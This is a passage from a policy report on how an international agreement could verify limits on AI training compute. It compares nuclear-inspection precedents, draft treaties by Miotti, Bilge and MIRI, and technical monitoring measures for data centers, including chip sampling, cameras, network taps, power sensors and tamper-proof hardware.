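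Companies can also finish such runs much faster than in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. In principle, the 2025 fleet could do 10,000 H100-years of work in a little over two days, so inspectors who took samples only once a year would have to rely entirely on retained records.

Inspections are easier to arrange because ownership is concentrated. Five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But inspections could be harder to negotiate because the capacity is unevenly spread across countries. At the end of 2024, over half of the large operators' capacity was in the United States and about a third of the remainder was in China, according to Synergy Research Group. If the sites are of similar size, an agreement requiring the same number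 of visits to every site would send inspectors to the United States three or four times as often as to China.

### A limited number of structured visits

An equal national quota would avoid that imbalance. Wasil and colleagues point to New START, which allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspectors had fixed tasks, such as counting the warheads on missiles and the nuclear weapons on bombers, or confirming that the other side had converted or destroyed a weapon. Wasil and colleagues call this limited number of highly structured inspections a suggestive precedent for data centers. The inspections did not continue through bad relations. Baker recounts that both sides suspended them when the pandemic began, and that Russia suspended its participation in the treaty during its invasion of Ukraine.

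A quota of 18 inspections a year would leave most data centers unvisited that year. If a country had 100 declared sites and inspectors chose one at random each time, each site would have about a 17 percent chance of at least one visit. Low coverage matters less with missiles, because a state would probably need many extra ones, at several bases, to gain a military advantage, but one large data center can hold an entire forbidden training run. Inspectors with a small quota would therefore have to concentrate on the biggest sites or rely on records that last for years.

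Wasil and colleagues list seven things inspectors could check. Five concern the equipment and the site: the chips' identifiers, their total computing power, whether they are approved models, whether anyone has tampered with them, and whether the operator has taken the required security measures. The other two, the chips' activity logs and the records of large training runs, concern what the chips have done, and New START's inspectors checked nothing comparable to either.

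For hardware checks, Wasil and colleagues' main precedent is the IAEA's tamper-evident seals. Each seal has a unique identifier, so a violator can't simply break one and attach another. The paper doesn't specify whether a data center's seals should go on chips, servers, cabinets or doors.

They also suggest that an agreement could require continuous monitoring of certain facilities, citing START I as the precedent. This would involve resident inspectors, who would be present at all times to catch violations such as tampering. The proposal leaves open which facilities would need them and how many inspectors it would take. An agreement could also allow challenge inspections at short notice, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

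Wasil and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in inspections. Inspectors need the host's agreement to enter, and the delay may give the host time to hide a violation. Thorough inspections are intrusive and take a lot of time and expertise. A host could also conceal hardware or falsify logs. Wasil and colleagues would combine inspections with tips from whistleblowers and chips that report their location, so that each method can cover gaps in the others. Location reporting would require states to modify or phase out the chips already in use. They leave the detection of forbidden inference to future research.

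### Where the nuclear comparison holds

In both studies, the ideas borrowed from arms control work best when inspectors have to find and count things. Chips are in some ways easier to account for than nuclear material, because each chip is either in its place or missing. A fuel plant may hold uranium as powder, pellets and scrap, and someone could take a little from each of many containers, so inspectors need precise measurements as well as a count. Baker adds that the supply of advanced chips is much more concentrated than that of uranium.

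The IAEA's record with declared material is also encouraging. Baker found no known attempt to divert a significant quantity from a facility under its comprehensive safeguards, which began about 50 years before he wrote. The lack of attempts makes the record hard to interpret, though. Inspections may have deterred cheating at declared sites, but Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria pursued weapons at secret facilities instead. In most of the cases Baker examined, the IAEA learned of such facilities from intelligence agencies.

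An AI developer might not need a secret facility to break an agreement, because the same chips can run a permitted model and then train a forbidden one. This makes seals much less useful than they are for nuclear material. An intact seal on a container of plutonium means that nobody has made a weapon from the contents, but chips can keep computing behind a sealed cabinet door, so the seal shows only that they haven't been moved. Seals would work as they do for plutonium only if the chips were switched off and in storage.

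Enrichment plants are a closer parallel to AI, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But making weapons-grade uranium scatters distinctive particles, which inspectors can collect with a cloth and send to a laboratory. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI, and no precedent in nuclear arms control for checking how someone has used software or computers. The chip log would have to provide that evidence instead, and his argument that AI verification could be about as manageable as nuclear verification depends on the log doing so.

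### What the two studies leave open

| Choice | Baker | Wasil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | No schedule; his cost estimate implies one round of chip sampling a year | "Periodic"; New START's 18 a year is only a precedent |
| Notice | Often short, with no number of hours | Short for challenge inspections; open for periodic visits |
| Random selection | Visit dates and chips; no rule for choosing sites | Open |
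| Length of stay | Open for visits; cameras at data centers, permanent monitors only at factories | Open for visits; inspectors always present at certain facilities |
| Access | Server rooms, other rooms, floor plans and sampled chips; limits on seeing data open | Chips, logs and training records; exact limits open |

Neither study gives a notice period in hours, but negotiators would find it hard to avoid setting one. Baker describes how states negotiating the IAEA's stronger inspection rights asked for minimum notice, partly because the officials escorting inspectors might not have access to every building. The same problem could arise at data centers. According to Synergy Research Group, about 40 percent of the big operators' capacity is in leased facilities, where the landlord may be able to open the building but not the tenant's servers.

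An agreement might also deliberately leave some of these choices open. Baker recommends starting with a limited system whose inspectors have flexible powers, because all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. When the IAEA strengthened its inspections in the 1990s, it could adopt new techniques such as environmental sampling under its existing agreements. But each state had to ratify wider access to sites, which took years longer, and many states still had not accepted it when Baker wrote.

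## Early draft treaties that leave the schedule to a future agency

The studies by Baker and by Wasil and colleagues discuss methods of inspection. A treaty has to turn such methods into duties that a government can accept or refuse, and a few campaigners began drafting such treaties in 2023. Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, published a complete text of 14 articles, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of such proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), credits the text to both Miotti and Akash Wasil, who led the study of verification methods in 2024.

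### Miotti's compute cap

The draft would ban AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP and require states to regulate those above a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP. It would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much computing they used.

Most of the monitoring provisions are in Article V. Each state promises "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty and reports the amount and location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware" to "relevant international authorities". The reporting procedure must allow "comprehensive verification of advanced hardware in declared facilities" and make it possible to detect undeclared ones. Each state also recognizes the need for a protocol that would let "independent evaluators" investigate within its borders, and promises to negotiate one in good faith. This clause is the closest the draft comes to a right of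 inspection, but nobody could use it to enter a data center until the states agreed on the protocol.

Article VI also leaves the inspecting body to future negotiations, which the parties promise to conduct in good faith. This international agency would verify compliance, research how to control powerful AI and adjust the two thresholds. The article doesn't say whether the agency would employ the independent evaluators or decide when they visit.

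The draft relies on reports and each state's own investigators to deal with suspected breaches. Article II requires states to report suspected dangerous development to the UN Security Council and to investigate credible threats. Article VIII sets up a hotline between leaders, protects whistleblowers and requires AI developers to share evidence of dangerous work. No article lets one state demand a visit to another. Under Article IV, each state must test "at regular intervals" whether it could quickly detect and stop a forbidden training run, but the article doesn't specify the interval or provide for outside observers.

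| Question | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| Who inspects | "Independent evaluators", with no definition; an agency still to be negotiated |
| What triggers a visit | No provision |
| Frequency | No provision for inspections; the parties hold a review conference at least once a year |
| Notice | No provision |
| Random selection | No provision |
| Permanent presence | No provision |
| Access | Verification of hardware in declared facilities; no rule on software, data or logs |

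The draft also leaves open which sites would be on the inspectors' list. It defines advanced hardware as powerful chips that can be used to build a system above the Danger Threshold. At 40 percent of its maximum rate, a single H100 performs 10²¹ operations in about 29 days, so almost any modern AI chip would qualify. But the draft doesn't say how many such chips make a "large concentration". A thousand H100s could reach the Moratorium Threshold in 29 days and a hundred could do so in 290, so even a cluster of a hundred chips could be worth inspecting. The number of declared sites and the inspectors' workload would depend on the minimum cluster size that negotiators chose.

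Inspectors would encounter other gaps in the draft. Article II bans developing, possessing or using systems above the Moratorium Threshold, but Article V only requires checks that hardware isn't being used to develop them. PaLM, a 2022 Google model trained with 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal to keep, but no clause provides for a search for stored copies. The draft also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, although developers commonly train in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, so inspectors would need a conversion rule to decide whether a training record showed a breach.

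A more serious problem is that the treaty would take effect 60 days after the second state ratified it, while the negotiations over the agency and the protocol have no deadline. A promise to negotiate in good faith doesn't oblige anyone to reach agreement, so the parties could be under the ban for years with little to rely on except each other's reports. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which Miotti names as one of his models, was stricter. It required states without nuclear weapons to start negotiating inspection agreements with the IAEA within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and to bring them into force within 18 months of starting. The NPT could set such deadlines partly because the IAEA already existed. The notes to *Article III* of a later draft treaty make the same comparison and conclude that an AI treaty must commit its parties to creating an agency.

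### TAISC and *A Narrow Path*

Miotti also drew on the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), a blueprint that Tolga Bilge published in 2023. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, TAISC would establish an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission and a Joint AI Safety Laboratory. Only the laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and even it could not develop models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

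These thresholds determine what an inspector would look for, but not when to visit. Outside the laboratory, inspectors would have to find runs a tenth the size of those that Miotti's draft would ban. A hundred H100s could finish such a run in 29 days. Inside the laboratory, large training runs would be legal up to the higher limit. Ten thousand H100s would reach that limit in about 72 days, and inspectors would need records of each run to tell whether it had continued past the limit.

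Miotti and Bilge later wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024), a three-phase policy plan, with Dave Kasten and James Newport for ControlAI, a campaign group. In the first phase, countries would adopt laws and create institutions meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, international institutions would keep rivalry between states from undoing those controls. In the third, scientists would work on AI that people can control. According to the executive summary, the plan would create a lasting system of international oversight, but the summary doesn't mention inspections of data centers.

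PauseAI, another campaign group, does list data center inspections in its treaty proposal, as one of nine ways to verify that nobody is carrying out dangerous training runs. Others include tracking chips, monitoring energy use and rewarding whistleblowers. The list has no schedule for any of them.

### Where to put the numbers

Drafters who want a schedule can write the numbers into the treaty, put them in an annex or let an agency set them. The INF Treaty set yearly quotas in its text. The Chemical Weapons Convention, another of Miotti's models, uses an annex. For one category of chemical plant, the annex requires random selection of sites, no more than two inspections per site a year and at least 120 hours' notice to the host. The annex is as binding as the treaty but easier to change. A technical change recommended by the convention's executive council takes effect unless a member objects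 within 90 days.

Miotti's draft uses none of these methods in full. A later negotiation would set the powers of the agency it calls for, so a government that signed would be agreeing to discuss inspections. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a later text from MIRI, combines methods by fixing some numbers and leaving most details to annexes.

The best argument for delegation is that a fixed inspection interval would soon become outdated. Miotti expects the thresholds to fall as better algorithms let developers do more with less computing, and his draft requires the parties to review the Moratorium Threshold at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues cite, would revise such thresholds as often as every couple of months. If the limit fell from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, a thousand H100s could reach it in three days instead of 29, and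 an interval based on the old limit would be ten times too long. Larger fleets would also require shorter intervals, since they finish a given run sooner.

Amending a treaty is slow, since each government may have to ratify the change. Miotti's draft has no article on amendments. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), a proposal from Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), addresses this by starting with a general agreement that states would extend through protocols and improve step by step. In domestic regulation, the EU's AI Act lets the EU AI Office revise its compute threshold, and a 2023 US executive order gave the commerce secretary a similar power. These are limited precedents for an international agency, because a legislature can overrule its own regulator, while a state's rivals may outvote it in the agency.

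Disagreement over the number of inspections can also prevent an agreement. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. The two governments also disagreed on other points, including how inspections would work. The treaty they signed that August left underground tests legal and provided for no inspections. If they had left the number to an agency, they might have signed a wider ban, but the same dispute could then have broken out after both had stopped testing.

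The main argument against leaving the schedule to a future agency is that a government can't judge how much of a burden an inspection clause will be until it knows who will come, how often, and what they may open. Some governments may refuse to sign without knowing this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War. Other governments may sign and later argue that the agency has gone too far. In February 1993 the IAEA used its discretion to request a special inspection of two sites in North Korea. The government refused, and a month later announced that it was leaving the NPT. That request arose from suspicion rather than from a routine schedule, but an agency that could decide how often to visit a country's most valuable data centers would face similar accusations of bias.

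A vague clause may also do little to discourage cheating. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research center, used 31 arms control agreements to build a score for the strength of verification. Its six variables include the depth of inspectors' access, their independence, and whether inspections are automatic or only on request. The center argues that these features affect whether a treaty can credibly deter cheating. Miotti's draft provides for independent inspectors but leaves the depth of their access and what triggers an inspection to later talks, so a state considering a breach could hope that those talks would fail.

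Those talks could also take a long time. The IAEA's model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s, thirteen years after the agency's founding, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Thirteen years somewhat overstates the delay, because the NPT, which created the need for that agreement, did not enter into force until 1970. But even a year or two would be a long wait under an AI treaty, because ten thousand H100s can finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days.

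José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas favor a framework convention for AI, in which states agree on general duties first and settle the details in later protocols. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Villalobos and Maas still advise drafters to specify the verification mechanisms at the start, create an institution to run them, and list the expected protocols with timelines for negotiating them. On inspections, Miotti's draft names the agency and the protocol that states would have to negotiate, but otherwise does not follow this advice.

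Drafters could also have the details ready before the treaty takes effect. Wasil and colleagues point out that the organization for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has established protocols for on-site inspections even though the treaty is not yet in force. Those inspections investigate possible nuclear explosions, so they are closer to challenge inspections than to routine visits, but protocols for both could be written early under an AI treaty. Governments would then know what they were accepting when they ratified.

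A treaty could also set the result inspections must achieve and let the agency work out the number of visits. Suppose it required a 95 percent chance of catching a breach at a declared site. By the calculation used earlier for Shavit's proposal, the agency would need about 12 randomly timed visits a year if reliable records lasted 90 days, and three if they lasted a year. The agency could then adjust the schedule as the technology changed. Governments would still want the treaty to cap the number of visits, because otherwise the agency could respond to poor records by coming every day.

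Limits on inspectors' access are better suited to the treaty text than the frequency of visits is. The right frequency depends on chips, thresholds and record-keeping, which all change quickly. A government's reluctance to let foreigners read its companies' code or its military's data is unlikely to change much from year to year, and a legislature would probably want to see the limits on access before voting on the treaty.

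## Installed equipment and visiting inspectors: technical studies of 2024 and 2025

An agency that scheduled its own visits would need to know what its equipment could record between them. Three technical studies deal with this. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed dozens of possible measures and estimated how long each would take to develop. Both worked at MIRI but did not write on its behalf. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues published a study that organized such measures into six layers, and Harack, Trager and colleagues published *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study of what kinds of agreements states could verify.

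The three studies are not fully independent, so agreement among them is partly agreement among the same people. Scher, who led the MIRI draft treaty, is also an author of the study by Harack and colleagues, and Miles Brundage is an author of both 2025 studies.

Scher and Thiergart assume that a government may spend billions of dollars to evade inspection. They emphasize that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. An inspector who is allowed to read the code running on a chip can tell whether the chip is training a model, whereas a device that could establish this without revealing the code would need years of development. Better equipment would let the host reveal less and could also reduce the number of visits.

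### Keeping track of the chips

Scher and Thiergart's simplest plan for locating chips needs little new technology. As in Baker's hypothetical agreement, governments report their AI chips and inspectors visit to check a random sample. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin in less than a year. They would add continuous on-site verification if routine visits were too infrequent to catch an operator who moved chips out and used them elsewhere. Cameras would point at the chips, and both sides would monitor the gates so that nobody could carry chips out unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart cite START's rules on continuous monitoring as a precedent. They expect a data center's existing fences and cameras to be good enough for the perimeter if both sides can monitor them.

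Inspectors would more likely install their own cameras inside the server rooms. The recordings could reveal theft, or that staff had added unregistered chips, tampered with a chip or changed the network connections.

Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras like the IAEA's, which inspectors can check on site. Inspectors would have to return before the storage filled up. If a camera could hold 100 days of recordings, a visit every three months would give them an unbroken record. Advance notice would do little harm, because the operator couldn't delete anything without leaving traces. But the inspectors might discover a theft three months late, and ten thousand stolen H100s could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in only 29 days. Live transmission would remove the delay, but the host would have to let pictures of a secure building leave the country continuously.

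Cameras can't show what a chip is computing. Baker and colleagues list cameras among 15 supplementary measures, which they consider too limited or too easy to evade to be used alone.

Another supplementary measure is to check for hidden rooms, which would have no cameras because inspectors wouldn't know about them. The IAEA checks the design of nuclear facilities for hidden rooms and piping, partly through visits during construction. Baker and colleagues propose similar checks for data centers, where a hidden room could hold an undeclared cluster of chips. Inspectors would compare the building with its plans before the walls were closed. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) also examines the IAEA's methods, one mechanism at a time, as a guide for AI.

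With design checks, most visits would take place during construction, before any chips arrived. The checks would suit the hundreds of large data centers that companies are still planning or building. At sites already in operation, inspectors would have to measure finished buildings and look for space that the plans didn't explain. An operator could also add a room later, so major building work would have to trigger another visit.

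Small sites make a regime based on visits much harder to run. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training, which splits one training run among several data centers, to make even sites with hundreds or a few thousand chips worth monitoring. They suggest that governments might have to register every data center that draws more than one megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s, in case its owner later installs AI chips. They estimate that there are thousands to tens of thousands of such sites, though only a small fraction of the world's data centers probably hold AI chips now. Monthly visits to 10,000 sites would take 120,000 inspections a year, about 41 times as many as the IAEA carries out.

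One proposed remedy is to move AI chips into a small number of data centers, so that inspectors would have fewer buildings to visit and equip with cameras. Companies would still own their chips and could use them remotely.

### The six layers

Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out what they are used for. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle check compliance on its own, so an agreement that used several would have backups. A complete layer has to confirm that the declared work happened and that it followed the rules. It also has to rule out undeclared work on known chips and the existence of large hidden clusters.

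| Layer | How it works | What people would do on site |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in AI chips | The chips log and sign traces of their own work | Check random chips for tampering, unless the chips are tamper-proof |
| 2. Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips or servers | Install the taps and check their enclosures |
| 3. Analog sensors | Devices measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals, and trusted computers compare the readings with the declared work | Install the sensors and check their enclosures |
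| 4. Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations in confidence | Meet employees regularly, on site or elsewhere |
| 5. Interviews | Inspectors question employees about an agreed list of subjects | Hold the interviews, on site or elsewhere |
| 6. National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Nothing that requires the host's cooperation |

Baker and colleagues would have the verifying side check compliance "at a chosen frequency", which leaves the parties to decide how often. They also assume that inspectors would return for routine tampering checks on a random sample of devices. Representatives of the host would accompany the inspectors, as in nuclear arms control.

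The layers are meant to catch activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Even two thousand H100s running for two months at 40 percent of their maximum rate would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the MIRI draft's limit. An operator could therefore break that limit with a run too small for the layers to catch reliably.

Layers 4 and 5 depend on the size of the workforce. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. On a project that large, any contributor might report a violation or accidentally reveal one in an interview. Baker and colleagues want employees to meet the inspecting side regularly and in person, because an employer could otherwise silence them. A host might accept these meetings more readily than visits to the chips, since they don't require access to the server rooms. But a government could restrict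 a forbidden project to a few people whom it vets and keeps under surveillance. Baker and colleagues also warn that developers will need fewer people as AI takes over more of their work.

### Devices attached to chips and networks

A network tap copies some of the traffic between parts of a cluster, and an analyst compares it with what the declared work should have produced. Taps between server racks would be the easiest to add, but they would miss traffic between chips in the same rack. To capture all communication between chips, manufacturers would have to redesign some of the most advanced hardware in the data center, which is often proprietary or comes in the same package as the chips. Taps are also useless if the operator encrypts the traffic and keeps the key.

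Analog sensors reveal less but don't need access to the data. Baker and colleagues would look for three signs of hidden work: the declared work runs more slowly than it should, the chips use more power than the declared work requires, or the pattern of the readings doesn't fit that work. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. If power comparisons had a 5 percent margin of error, an operator of that size could hide the work of 5,000 chips, which could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. With a 1 percent margin, it could hide 1,000 chips, which would need 29 days. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors suit rules under which a small amount of undeclared computing does no serious harm.

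Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about restricting the network itself. Many chips training one model on different portions of the data must keep exchanging gradients, the corrections that each has calculated for the model's weights. Chips that answer users' questions mostly need to send out text, which takes far less network capacity. Inspectors could therefore require the operator to divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Without reading any code, they would check the network equipment in person and leave cameras to show whether anyone changed it.

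Visits alone wouldn't be enough, because an operator with ten thousand H100s could reconnect the groups after an inspector left, finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days and restore the slow connections before the next visit. The cameras close this gap, but better distributed training could work over slower connections, and strict limits on connection speed would block permitted uses that involve images or video. A single group of 128 H100s could also reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 226 days, so under the MIRI limit inspectors would need another way to check what each group was doing.

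Another of Scher and Thiergart's methods combines sensors with temporary access to code. An inspector reads the code while the operator runs its usual permitted work, and sensors record the chips' power draw and network traffic. Afterward, inspectors need only the sensor readings as long as these stay close to the recorded pattern. If the readings change a lot, or the operator makes a major change to its software, an inspector has to read the code again. A company that introduced a new model every month might therefore need at least 12 visits a year, while one that kept running the same model might need very few.

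Such frequent access would expose valuable code. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a host might allow it if the inspectors lived on site and had limited communication with their home country. These inspectors would be fully resident, with more access than the Americans had at Votkinsk but much less personal freedom.

The most ambitious device is a Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG. In one version, a sealed box contains an AI chip and a second, simpler processor that checks or restricts what the AI chip does. The box destroys the AI chip if anyone breaks in. Inspectors could fit such boxes to existing chips during a single period of access. Scher and Thiergart argue that if the boxes worked, inspectors wouldn't need to know where the chips were, and most of the reasons for routine visits would disappear.

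Both sides would have to trust these devices. The host would worry about hidden functions for spying or sabotage, and the inspectors about false readings. Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same simple, published designs. The host would scan the devices before installation and take apart a random sample. It could also keep them off the internet. Unless the parties agreed on another way to send the data out, inspectors would then have to collect it in person or rely on a trusted computer at the site to analyze it.

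Inspectors would check a random sample of the enclosures for tampering. As with Shavit's chips, if someone had altered 1 percent of them, a sample of about 300 would usually include at least one altered enclosure. A small team could therefore do the checks even at a very large data center.

Repairs could require more people than the checks. Suppose a site has 100,000 monitoring devices, one per chip, and 1 percent fail each year. Someone would have to replace nearly three a day. The operator's technicians could do this on camera and keep the old devices for inspectors to examine later. If the inspecting side insisted on doing the work itself, it would need resident staff at every large site. Sealed boxes would also complicate the operator's own repairs, because its technicians couldn't open one to replace a faulty part without destroying the chip. Installing one device per server rack instead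 of one per chip would reduce the work but make the readings less precise.

### Recomputation at a trusted facility

Taps and sensors produce data that someone has to compare with the operator's declarations. Shavit proposed doing this on a trusted cluster, and later studies describe the arrangement in more detail. In the version by Baker and colleagues, the inspecting side supplies, secures and runs the computers. The host supervises their use and controls everything that leaves the building. It can search staff for storage devices on their way out, check what appears on their screens and block radio signals with a metal enclosure.

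As in Shavit's scheme, the cluster repeats parts of the declared work, but it can repeat inference as well as training. The inspectors may need the same kind of chips the operator used, and these may come from a supplier they don't trust. To guard against chips rigged to confirm false results, Baker and colleagues suggest converting some of the operator's programs to run on the inspectors' own hardware and comparing the results.

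Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that the parties build, maintain and secure together. At the operator's data center, the chips' own security features or separate network devices would first generate commitments, short codes that fix the content of the center's code and data as Shavit's hashes fix a model's weights. The operator would later send the actual data, encrypted, to the neutral site, where computers would confirm that the data match the commitments and test whether the work followed the rules. The inspecting side could keep some of its tests secret, and neither side would see the other's material.

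A facility like this would bring much of the detailed work to one place. A few dozen specialists could work there permanently and check data from hundreds of sites, so the inspecting side would need fewer experts in the operators' buildings. The specialists might have to accept isolation. Scher and Thiergart mention on-site staff with little outside contact, and Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of physically isolating volunteers who have seen intermediate results.

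Inspectors would still have to visit the operators, because a commitment is useless if the operator can produce it on one machine and do forbidden work on another. Harack and colleagues therefore assume that both sides first inspect all the hardware in every relevant data center and then monitor it continuously. That implies a long initial inspection at each site, followed by continuous on-site verification, though not necessarily by resident inspectors.

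Military data centers may not allow routine visits. Harack and colleagues recommend research into data centers in containers, which inspectors could verify before armed forces moved them to secret locations. Anyone who visited a container after the move would learn where it was, so the installed equipment would have to work unattended, or the owner would have to bring the container back for inspection.

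### Development times and the state of the technology in 2026

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long each measure would take to design and put into use. "High" feasibility means they knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means some invention is needed, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year.

| Measure | Estimated time | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
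| Counting chips and checking their identifiers | Under 1 year | High |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | Under 1 year | High |
| Emergency shutdown | Under 1 year | High |
| Joint monitoring of perimeter and gates | Under 2 years | High |
| Power and network readings with temporary code access | Under 2 years | High |
| Sensors for chip activity | 1–3 years | High |
| Recomputation of part of the declared work | 1–5 years | Medium |
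| Trusted data center | 1–6 years | Medium |
| FlexHEG | 2–5 years | Medium |

They have low confidence in most of these figures and call their assumptions very optimistic. The estimates assume that governments respond to AI with the urgency that the United States showed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. No government has responded with anything like that urgency, so the two-year measures aren't necessarily close to ready, even though almost two years have passed.

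Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years to develop the quickest kind of FlexHEG, plus a year to manufacture it and fit it to existing chips. The estimates differ partly because Harack and colleagues have simpler devices in mind, which older factories could make and which wouldn't have to destroy a chip. Both studies expect new features inside the chips to take years. Harack and colleagues conclude that states couldn't verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

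Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expect a determined state to be able to evade the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers have solved a long list of problems. They would start with pilot programs, then have the best available experts try to break the systems, and only then begin mass production. In early 2025, most of the problems on their list were receiving little or no work. They mention $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, which is less than the price of 140 H100s at $30,000 each, and an expected $2 million to $10 million for chip-based mechanisms announced in 2025.

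Some parts have been tested in practice. By mid-2025 the UK AI Security Institute had run a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, that used confidential computing for safety evaluations. The pilot is relevant to checking whether a declared model follows the rules, but it provides little evidence about catching an operator who declares the wrong model, since everyone involved was cooperating.

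Work published in 2026 has added detail to the designs. The hashing scheme in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* resembles the network approach of Harack and colleagues. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* leaves the checking of declared work to other methods, so power sensors still depend on a trusted facility or something equivalent. Harack still presented tools that protect secrets as something that could make AI governance credible in *AI Verification*, an April 2026 article for the legal and policy site Lawfare. None of this equipment has yet had to withstand a government trying to cheat on an AI agreement.

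### If the equipment fails or one side stops trusting it

If inspectors couldn't trust the devices, Scher and Thiergart would rely mostly on people instead. Inspectors would need to see more, including the code, and some might have to live at the site. The studies' other answers require less access, but this one doesn't depend on a second piece of equipment working. The host would have to let foreigners read its code, though, and it may be in the middle of a dispute about whether it broke the first device.

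Scher and Thiergart would use shutdowns only as a last resort, in emergencies or during a transition, because the chips may be running essential services. The operator could disconnect a data center from its main and backup power supplies, and inspectors could probably confirm this from outside by measuring its power draw. Alternatively, the operator could unplug only the AI chips. Cameras or a brief visit would be enough to confirm that the chips were unplugged and so couldn't train anything. Scher and Thiergart also advise keeping AI chips in separate buildings from other computers, so that a shutdown doesn't stop unrelated work.

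If the network taps failed, Baker and colleagues would rely on the remaining layers of sensors, interviews and intelligence. If the evidence remained unclear, the inspecting side could, in order of increasing severity, ask for clarification, investigate a specific question, demand more intrusive measures of limited scope, demand a temporary pause of the cluster or impose partial penalties. More visits would therefore come before a shutdown, but the steps do not explicitly include resident inspectors.

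The layers may be less independent than this suggests. Taps and sensors both require inspectors to enter the site and check the enclosures, so a government that expelled the inspectors would weaken both. It could also forbid interviews and end the whistleblower program. That would leave only national intelligence, which is available even without an agreement.

Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement could use two technical systems in parallel, one based on the chips' security features and the other on the network devices, so that a flaw in one would leave the other working. But both systems use the neutral data center and need continuous monitoring of the hardware, so a failure in the data center or the monitoring would affect both. They also consider a parallel system based on personnel, which states could set up comparatively quickly, but they think it less suitable as an agreement's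 main support. They leave negotiators to decide whether people should judge every case or only those where the automatic checks are ambiguous.

How long an agreement can go without working equipment depends on its compute limit. Under a limit as low as MIRI's, a team that needed a week to arrive could be too late. Resident inspectors could take over immediately, but the inspecting side would have to pay for them through the years when the equipment worked. Pausing operations until a visiting team arrives would be cheaper for the inspecting side and would give the operator a strong reason to keep the devices working.

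A rival could claim to distrust a device in order to stop a competitor's data center. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement actions, which would make such abuse harder in an agreement with many members. If the United States and China were the only parties, the same rule would let the suspected government veto the pause.

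## Continuous on-site verification: the MIRI draft agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI published in November 2025, would allow larger groups of AI chips to keep running only under continuous on-site monitoring. If the monitoring can't establish what the chips are doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

The draft has 15 articles, most with commentary. Under Article III, an Executive Council governs the agreement by consensus, and its only members at first are the United States and China. Other countries can join without a seat on the council. A Coalition Technical Body coordinates the inspections, and either council member can veto its decisions. Article IV covers permitted training runs, Articles V and VII cover declared sites, and Article X covers suspected violations.

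### Which sites go on the register

Article V covers any set of AI chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents, whether the chips are in one place or linked by fast connections. Three servers with eight H100s each in the same building would be covered. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the draft from May 2026, the limit is about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university lab. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

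Each party has 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register must give the chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where available, and the party must update it at least every 90 days. Shavit's random sampling would need a list like this, but the draft doesn't provide for sampling from it.

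Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 H100s as a compromise. That many would need two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP, and few private individuals own them. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce, because small clusters are difficult to find. Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, so they can stay outside the declared sites. A hundred such pairs, or 1,600 H100s, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster. The draft prohibits linking them for this purpose and restricts research on distributed training, but inspectors at declared sites would not see these servers.

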